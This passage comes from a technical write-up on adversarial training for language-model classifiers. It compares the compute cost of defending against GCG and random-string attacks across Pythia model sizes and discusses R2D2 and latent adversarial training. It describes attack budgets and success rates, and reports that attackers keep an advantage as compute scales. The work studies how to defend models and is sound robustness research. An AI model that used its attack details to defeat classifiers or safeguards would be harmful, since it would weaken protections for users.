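All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so the compute for their original training grew in proportion to N. With exponents below 1, the compute for adversarial training grows more slowly than that, so it becomes a smaller percentage of the original training compute as models get larger. For spam, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the target, but each example took more compute.

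The exponents may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for far fewer, but the attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over every run. Small models therefore spent more rounds on weak attacks, which probably raised the compute they needed and lowered the exponents. Among the four smallest models, which trained for the same number of rounds, the spam exponent was 0.25, but its interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the change in recipe mattered.

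No model of any size reached the target when trained on random strings, a weaker attack, instead of GCG prompts. GCG still succeeded on at least 15% to 35% of examples at the best checkpoints, depending on the task, so Canale could not fit an exponent. The random attack made up to 1,024 to 2,048 tries per example, each with one forward pass, while GCG's 8 to 64 steps took roughly 1,000 to 8,300 passes. Because these ranges overlap, the poor result seems to come from undirected search as well as from lower compute.

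Reaching the 10% target also does not make a classifier secure against longer attacks. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, even after adversarial training. At every model size they studied, doubling both sides' compute favored the attacker.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies varied the attacked fraction while keeping everything else fixed. Howe and colleagues made 200 new attacks in every round. The attacked share of their training set rose from 20% to 80% over the first four rounds, but the model and the length of the attack changed at the same time. The R2D2 results come from one setting, with eight refreshed prompts per update.

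The pool experiments also lack a baseline that runs a new search for every attacked training example, so they do not measure how much robustness is lost by reusing attacks. They do show that training with far fewer searches is feasible and can make models much more robust.

Embedding and activation attacks make that baseline computationally practical. LAT on Llama takes 7.25 times as much compute as ordinary training, according to the operation count by He and colleagues. Attacking a random quarter of the examples and training normally on the rest would make training about 2.8 times as fast as full LAT, compared with 1.2 times for the reduced-copy method on the same model. In the image studies, attacking similar random fractions of the examples preserved most of the robustness, but these language-model experiments do not test whether the same holds for text.
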